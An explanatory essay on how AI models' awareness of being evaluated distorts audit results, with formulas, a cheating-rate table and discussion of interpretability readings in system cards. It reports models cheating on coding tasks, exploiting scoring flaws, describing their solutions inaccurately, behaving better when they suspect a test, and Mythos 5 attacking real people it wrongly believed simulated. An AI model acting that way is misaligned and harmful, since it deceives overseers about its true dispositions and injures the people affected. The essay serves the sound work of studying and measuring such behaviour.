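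A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it, using an automated investigator that reads transcripts and uses interpretability tools, and a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readings connect the awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card gives little information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

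The size of the effect matters because test results mix two kinds of behaviour:

rate of misbehaviour = q × rate when suspicious + (1 − q) × rate when not suspicious

Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 percent otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of audit runs, the auditor measures a misbehavior rate of 1.36 percent. If it suspects a test in only 20 percent of deployment runs, the real rate is 8.2 percent, about six times as high. The audit would be accurate if the model were just as suspicious in deployment, or if suspicion had no effect on its behavior. An auditor therefore also has to estimate how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

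It would be tempting to look only at the few test runs in which the model wasn't suspicious. With 500 runs and a q of 0.96, there would be about 20 of them, and they may differ from the others in ways that matter, for example because their tasks were easier. Changing the model's belief deliberately is a better method. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a coding environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These are the percentages of runs in which the models took a shortcut:

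| Model | Without the line | With the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 | −4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 | −27 |

The difference between the models depended on the situation. The newer model cheated less often with or without the line, but its advantage was 23 points without it and 46 with it. An audit that looked like a benchmark would have made the improvement seem twice as large. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and its author calls the findings tentative. On a task from an ordinary coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the scoring. In some other runs, it described its solutions inaccurately, which at first made cheating look like honest work.

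AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. If it was training, the disposition has changed, but if it was awareness, the models may only be responding to the test. Repeating the same kind of test won't show which explanation is right, even if the test is reliable.

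Anthropic has also used steering to weaken the internal representation of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview, its frontier model from April 2026. The model's behaviour became slightly worse. This method doesn't require changing the text, but it needs controls because steering may disturb more than that representation.

Bad behaviour in a test matters even if the model suspected it was being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In the original incident the people were real, so the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation had caused real harm. The researchers recommend that evaluators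 count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was at stake. Good behaviour from a suspicious model is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

### Internal readings in system cards

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a long report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 cards already contain both character scores and readings of internal states, produced by different methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that model's card. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, served as investigators and judges. It also reports that Mythos Preview's character traits were broadly stronger than before, with a marked increase in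 support for users' autonomy. These scores describe behaviour in transcripts, not positions along persona directions.

Running about two sessions per scenario is a sensible way to estimate a general level, for the reasons given in the variance example, but it is a weak test of any one scenario. Two independent runs would miss a behaviour that appears in nine of 43 runs about 63 percent of the time.

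The internal readings mostly help to interpret particular episodes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that in some early versions of Mythos Preview, a representation of guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing became active, and the model went ahead with the action anyway. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it carries them out. The card adds that the model doesn't always say so when it is aware of being evaluated. The November card for Mythos 5.2 extends such readings from single episodes to a count over many transcripts.

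An active representation of guilt evidently doesn't stop the action, so a high reading is no sign of a conscientious character. It might serve as an alarm, which depends on how often it is active when nothing is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is active in 90 percent of transgressive steps and 2 percent of ordinary ones, and that one step in 1,000 is transgressive. Then only about 4 percent of alarms would be real:

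0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.04

A monitor could still use the persona-direction reading to choose which steps to examine more closely, but a system card that reported only the striking episodes would make the reading seem far more informative than it is.

The count in the Mythos 5.2 card is closer to what an auditor needs for claims about disposition, because it covers many scenarios and compares several models. The published share of 43 percent combines all the scenarios. If Anthropic repeated each scenario and reported its scores separately, readers could see whether Mythos 5.2 is somewhat more suspicious everywhere or very suspicious in a few kinds of test. The same breakdown would work for readings along a sycophancy or warmth direction, once someone had checked those directions in each scenario.
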